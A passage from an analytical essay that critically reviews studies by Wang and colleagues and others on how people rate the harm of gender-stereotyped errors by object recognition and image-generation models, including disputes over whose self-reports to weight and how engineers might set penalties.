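Chance is a simpler explanation. Averaging the three comparisons with neutral objects, weighted by sample size, gives a reduction of about 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.23. The benefit may be real, but it is probably small. It also came from sets of pictures that all contradicted the stereotype, while an even split of women and men had no effect. Seeing ovens wrongly labelled in a few photos of men would be a far weaker treatment.

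Explicit beliefs about brilliance did not change in the two studies that measured them. Users also may not want counter-stereotypical pictures. When Sim and colleagues asked people to choose a policy for image generators, 44% wanted pictures that match the real workforce, 32% wanted equal numbers and 4% chose the counter-stereotypical option. The wording probably lowered that last figure, because the option described showing more women than men in professions generally, whereas the pictures in the experiment had also included male nurses and receptionists.

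Written replies to stereotypes have done no better. Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, showed 1,247 people ten short exchanges in the style of social media. One group saw only neutral topics. The other groups also saw five stereotypes, such as the claim that women are bad at science, followed by a bland reply or one of two kinds of rebuttal written by ChatGPT. One kind gave contrary facts, and the other pointed out that anyone can have the trait.

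Participants rated the two kinds of rebuttal 63 and 64 out of 100 for effectiveness. But neither kind significantly changed the average result on an implicit test of how strongly people associate women with family and men with careers, and neither changed explicit bias. Participants' ratings were also unrelated to their implicit scores. Anyone who chooses a remedy by asking users whether it seems effective could easily choose one that doesn't reduce bias.

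Kiritchenko and colleagues report that contrary facts reduced implicit bias among people over 35 (p = 0.01) and increased it among younger women. They call the second result significant at p = 0.09, but the usual threshold is 0.05, and with so many subgroups a few low p-values would occur by chance. The result for the group who read five openly sexist posts without any rebuttal is more telling. That group showed no clear increase in bias, so three mislabelled photos are unlikely to have a large effect.

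### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most in what the images gave people reason to believe. A page of images of perukers looks like a sample of people who do the job, so someone who sees nine men and one woman and concludes that perukers are usually men is drawing a sensible conclusion from the only evidence available. When a model wrongly detects an oven in a picture of a woman, the error gives no such evidence about women. It mainly shows that the model makes mistakes, and a viewer would have to notice that all the mistakes involved women before inferring anything more.

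People's existing beliefs also affect how much an image influences them. Most Americans have no opinion about perukers but have long been familiar with the stereotype that women belong in kitchens. This helps to explain why images that contradicted expectations often had more effect than images that confirmed them. It can't be the whole explanation, because Guilbeault and colleagues strengthened gender associations even for familiar jobs such as modelling.

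The choice between implicit and explicit measures does not clearly explain why the results differ. Guilbeault and colleagues found their best-supported effect on explicit ratings, Sim and colleagues found theirs only on an implicit test, and Kiritchenko and colleagues found no overall effect on either. How closely the question matches the images seems to matter more. The clearest changes came when researchers showed people images of an occupation and then asked about the gender of people in that occupation. Most of the null results came from questions that require a further inference from the images, such as those about women's competence or men's brilliance.

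Study 3a included one closely matched question, about who uses ovens. But its participants had seen only three relevant photos, all labelled as mistakes, whereas participants in the Google experiment had searched for 22 occupations and chosen the images themselves.

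## Ratings of how harmful errors feel to women and men

After finding no clear effect on beliefs, attitudes or behaviour in Study 3a, Wang and colleagues studied experiential harm by asking people how bad different errors felt.

For Study 3b, 50 women and 50 men rated errors from 0 (not at all harmful) to 9 (extremely harmful). The researchers described each kind of error, rather than showing it on a search page, and asked how personally harmful it was. They compare this to reading about a faulty system in the news or hearing about it from a friend. The stereotyped objects were the oven and hair dryer for women and the baseball glove and necktie for men, and each had a neutral counterpart, such as a bowl for the oven. Everyone rated all three kinds of error, so a person who rated everything high wouldn't distort the comparison.

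### Ovens, hair dryers, gloves and ties

Participants rated stereotype-reinforcing errors 0.62 points more harmful than neutral ones (95% interval 0.32 to 0.91). Nearly all of this difference came from women, whose ratings differed by 1.06 points. The difference for men was 0.18 points, with an interval that includes zero.

Participants also rated reinforcing errors 0.28 points worse than stereotype-violating ones, but the difference misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062). Women and men again differed, with women rating reinforcing errors 0.73 points worse and men rating them 0.16 points better, though the men's result could easily be due to chance.

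In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues report that women rated errors reinforcing stereotypes about women (such as an oven wrongly detected in a photo of a woman) 1.06 points worse than neutral errors. Women rated errors reinforcing stereotypes about men (such as a tie wrongly detected in a photo of a man) almost the same, at 1.05 points worse, while men rated them only 0.03 points worse. These results don't fit the researchers' expectation that the stereotyped group would report the most harm. One possible reason, which the draft mentions, is that a stereotype about men can exclude women. For example, the belief that baseball is for men makes a woman who plays it seem out of place.

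It is less certain that the scale measured hurt feelings, because participants' ratings of personal harm closely tracked their ratings of harm to society. Some participants may have been expressing disapproval both times. According to the draft's discussion, men did not find reinforcing errors worse for society than neutral ones, but its table shows that they did for stereotypes about men, by 0.66 points (0.15 to 1.17).

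### Sixty objects and four feelings

For Study 4, Wang and colleagues recruited more people (150 women and 150 men) and used more objects (60 from the OpenImages survey). Twenty were the objects that raters most often linked with women, twenty were those most often linked with men, and twenty were neutral. Participants again answered from 0 to 9, but the question was more specific and named the feelings upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed, which the researchers took from a standard psychological questionnaire on mood.

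Participants rated reinforcing errors 0.50 points worse than neutral ones, and this time the difference was clear among men as well as women. Ratings of reinforcing and violating errors barely differed overall (−0.04, interval −0.13 to 0.05). But this average combines two opposite reactions, which can be seen by comparing the 2023 draft's figures for violating errors with the others.

| Raters | Reinforcing compared with neutral | Violating compared with neutral | Reinforcing compared with violating |
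|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Men | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.34 |

Women and men both disliked errors that reinforce stereotypes and errors that violate them. Women disliked the reinforcing errors more, while men disliked the violating errors more. These differences are well beyond what chance would usually produce, but they are small, at a quarter to a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 9.

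A general tendency among women to report more harm would not explain this pattern. Each comparison in Study 4 is between kinds of error, so a habit of giving higher ratings would largely cancel out, and it could not make men and women rank the errors in opposite orders. Such a tendency may exist, though. In *Just a strange pic*, a separate project at Google, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate AI-generated images from 0 to 4 for how harmful they found them. Women averaged 0.98 and men 0.77. The researchers suspected that women were reacting to images of women, but the difference hardly changed when they removed 350 sexual or gender-related images.

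### Lipstick on men, ties on women

To find out why violating errors bothered men, Wang and colleagues used a distinction from the theory of gender performance between "costume", which is how someone looks, and "script", which is how they behave and what they like. People may react more strongly to a man in lipstick than to a man with a doll. The researchers classed 13 of the 40 stereotyped objects as wearable by hand. They had not preregistered this analysis, so it is better suited to suggesting an explanation than to confirming one.

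For the other 27 objects, women rated reinforcing errors 0.49 points worse than violating ones, and men made no distinction (−0.03). The regression then estimates an interaction, which is how much this difference changes when the object is wearable. It was 0.69 points for women and 0.94 for men, both towards finding violating errors worse. Wang and colleagues describe the interaction as if it were the whole difference between the two errors on wearable objects. To get that difference, one has to add the two parts:

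women: 0.49 − 0.69 = −0.20

men: −0.03 − 0.94 = −0.97

Men therefore rated it almost one point more harmful when a model wrongly reported something like lipstick in a photo of a man than in a photo of a woman. Women's ratings differed in the same direction, but by only 0.20 points, and a rough calculation from the published intervals puts this difference between about zero and 0.4.

Nine of the 13 wearable objects are linked with women: lipstick, cosmetics, face powder, perfume, hair spray, necklace, handbag, brassiere and "fashion accessory". Only the tie, suit, cowboy hat and football helmet are linked with men. The reaction might therefore be to femininity and have little to do with clothes. The 2023 draft reports separate estimates for each group of objects, and adding them in the same way gives the differences below. Positive numbers mean that reinforcing errors felt worse than violating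 errors, and negative numbers mean the opposite.

| Raters | Objects linked with | Not wearable | Wearable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women | 0.32 | −0.42 |
| Women | Men | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Men | Women | −0.02 | −1.04 |
| Men | Men | −0.03 | −0.78 |

For men, whether an object was wearable mattered regardless of which gender it was linked with. They disliked a tie wrongly reported on a woman as well as lipstick wrongly reported on a man, though the evidence for ties rests on four objects. Women objected to wrongly reported lipstick but not to wrongly reported ties.

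The table also complicates the main finding about women, because almost all of their overall difference of 0.25 comes from objects linked with men, such as trucks and hammers. Women did find it worse when a model attached an oven or something similar to a woman than to a man. But their reactions to the 11 non-wearable and nine wearable objects linked with women roughly cancel out, so across all 20 they showed no clear difference in how bad they found errors about women and errors about men.

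### Three explanations, none of them measured

Wang and colleagues offer three explanations for the reaction to wearable objects. One is backlash, the tendency to penalise people who break gender norms. Another is precarious manhood, the theory that men have to keep proving their manhood and become anxious when something threatens it. The third is transphobia, which here means a negative reaction when someone's clothes or make-up don't match the gender they appear to be. The researchers cite earlier findings that cisgender men are especially hostile towards transgender women.

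In Study 4, the researchers recorded how participants felt about an error, but not the participants' views on gender or their reasons for the rating.

Research on masculinity makes the second explanation plausible. *Body creams and electric screwdrivers* reports that men expressed more sexism after having to choose a body cream than after having to choose an electric screwdriver, while women's answers did not depend on the product. But those men were choosing for themselves, whereas the men in Study 4 read about a mistake in somebody else's photo. Precarious manhood also doesn't obviously explain why men minded a tie on a woman. Backlash and transphobia fit that result better, since both concern mismatches in either direction.

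The explanations may also overlap, because precarious manhood may be a cause of transphobia. A literature review in *Guy Talk, Precarious Masculinity, and Men's Sexual Health* describes research in which heterosexual men were negative about effeminate men and trans people because any association with femininity threatened their own masculinity.

A more mundane possibility is that lipstick on a man looks like a more absurd mistake. The raters in the Google project often treated distorted faces, or images that didn't match the request, as harmful, although nobody had asked them about quality. The absurdity could likewise have irritated people in Study 4. This might explain women's mild dislike of misplaced lipstick, but it doesn't easily explain why men's reaction was so much stronger.

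### Whether some reports should count for less

After Study 3b, the case for trusting self-reports seemed straightforward. In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues say that researchers should probably prioritise women's responses when addressing gender stereotypes. They base this on standpoint epistemology, which they had also used to justify counting feelings as harm, and on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice. One form of epistemic injustice is testimonial injustice, in which listeners give a speaker too little credit because of prejudice about the speaker. A researcher who dismisses women's distress as merely subjective may be committing this injustice.

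If every report of harm counts equally, men's ratings of lipstick mean that engineers should work hard to keep models from falsely detecting it in photos of men. A model could learn to do this by ignoring lipstick whenever a man is in the picture, and then a search for "lipstick" would also miss men who really wear it. Wang and colleagues conclude that if men's reaction comes from precarious manhood or transphobia, engineers should give it less weight. They admit that this qualifies their earlier claim that researchers should take people at their word.

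The principle is right. Someone who is upset by a photo of two men kissing really is upset, but a photo app shouldn't hide the picture for that reason. But nobody knows whether the men in Study 4 had a motive of this kind. Wang and colleagues accepted women's ratings without asking about motives, and looked for discreditable motives only when men's ratings were unwelcome. If researchers do this routinely, self-reports can only confirm their views about harm.

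Women also rated lipstick and similar objects as worse on men, by 0.42 points in the draft's figures. If intolerance explains that reaction, it is a reason to discount some of women's ratings too. A man may also have a good reason to object. A trans man whose phone detects a brassiere in his photo could reasonably take it as a denial that he is a man, and a rule that discounts men's complaints about feminine clothing would discount his too.

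Wang and colleagues could defend giving priority to women's reports without knowing anyone's motive. They started from a definition of microaggressions that covers only oppressed groups, so even a man's sincere annoyance at a false lipstick label would not qualify. This definition supports giving women priority in general, but it can't show that a particular man's rating expresses prejudice, and it offers no guidance on women's own dislike of lipstick on men.

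Wang and colleagues reply that researchers should "think critically about why people self-report harm". This is a good answer, but it requires evidence about people's reasons, which researchers know how to collect. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people rated how toxic 15 social media posts were and answered questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. In *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search* (2018), Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues measured viewers' sexism and found that more sexist people were less likely to notice and report gender bias in the results.

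Wang and colleagues used a short sexism scale in Study 3a but not in Study 4. Including it there, along with a scale of attitudes towards trans people, would have shown whether the men who most disliked lipstick on men were also the most prejudiced. Instead, they recommend in the draft that future researchers ask about participants' beliefs and worldviews.

### What the ratings would mean for a repair

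The choice of whose reports to count can reverse an engineer's priorities. A simple calculation, which Wang and colleagues do not make, shows how. On the Study 4 figures, reinforcing errors count as worse than violating ones only if

women's share of the weight × 0.25 > men's share of the weight × 0.34

This holds only if women's ratings get more than about 58% of the weight. With equal weights, violating errors are rated very slightly worse. The 58% threshold could range from 37% to 78% if we used the far ends of the two intervals.

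For objects nobody wears, women's ratings need only about 6% of the weight for reinforcing errors to count as worse, so an engineer worried about ovens hardly needs to decide whose ratings matter more. For wearable objects, no weighting by gender would make reinforcing errors count as worse, because women, like men, rated them as less harmful on average. An engineer who thinks intolerance lies behind the ratings of lipstick would have to discount them for that reason, regardless of the rater's gender.

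An object recognition model scores each possible label and reports the object if the score passes a threshold. The usual technical remedy for harmful errors is to raise that threshold. Raising it for "oven" would affect photos of men as well as women, and the model would miss more real ovens. Wang and colleagues argue that one stricter threshold per label is not enough, because the harm depends on both the object and the person pictured.

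Engineers could instead give errors for each combination of object and group their own penalty and train the model to keep the total penalty low. Detecting an oven that isn't there might carry a larger penalty in a photo of a woman than in a photo of a man, while the same error with a bowl would carry a small penalty in either. Wang and colleagues accept this only as a starting point, because whoever sets the penalties has to decide whose distress matters. If engineers copied the average ratings from Study 4, they would set a high penalty for lipstick errors in photos of men and build the disputed reaction into the model. The model would also have to infer people's gender from their appearance, so it could apply the wrong penalty to anyone whose gender it got wrong.

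### Who rated the errors, and who didn't

The researchers did not recruit non-binary people for these ratings or for the surveys of stereotyped objects. Wang and colleagues call this a harmful limitation. It is especially serious for lipstick and ties, because non-binary people are often judged for how they present their gender and the study lacks their views. All four researchers identify as cisgender and say they have no direct experience of the transphobic harm they discuss.

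Everyone in the study lived in the United States, and 227 of the 300 people in Study 4 were white. Race may matter at least as much as gender for such ratings. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) analysed the ratings from the Google project and estimated a 55% probability that a woman would rate an image as more harmful to herself than a man would to himself. They estimated a 57% probability that a Black rater would give a higher rating than a white rater.

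The results also may not apply to stereotypes about other groups. In *Identities are not Interchangeable (2025)*, Angelina Wang criticises researchers who move findings and test items freely from one group to another. One benchmark inserted every group into every stereotype, so it turned a stereotype about women into "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" and counted that as a stereotype too. The 2023 draft predicts that stereotyped errors will feel worse than neutral ones for race as well, but that the contrast between reinforcing and violating errors will not hold for race.

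People also might not notice these errors in ordinary use. A description such as "the model finds ovens in photos of women" states the pattern outright, whereas someone scrolling through search results would have to spot it. The ratings may therefore exaggerate how much a single page of results would upset someone, though they could also understate the effect of seeing the same insult every week.

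Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, asked 122 Spanish speakers how far they agreed with statements about women and men, and found no consistent difference between women's and men's answers. Half of the statements in the main questionnaires came from Google's autocomplete, such as one that men suppress their feelings. Only 32 participants were women, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. More importantly, it measured agreement rather than how harmful the statements felt, and a woman and a man can reject the same sexist statement equally firmly while only one of them feels insulted by it.
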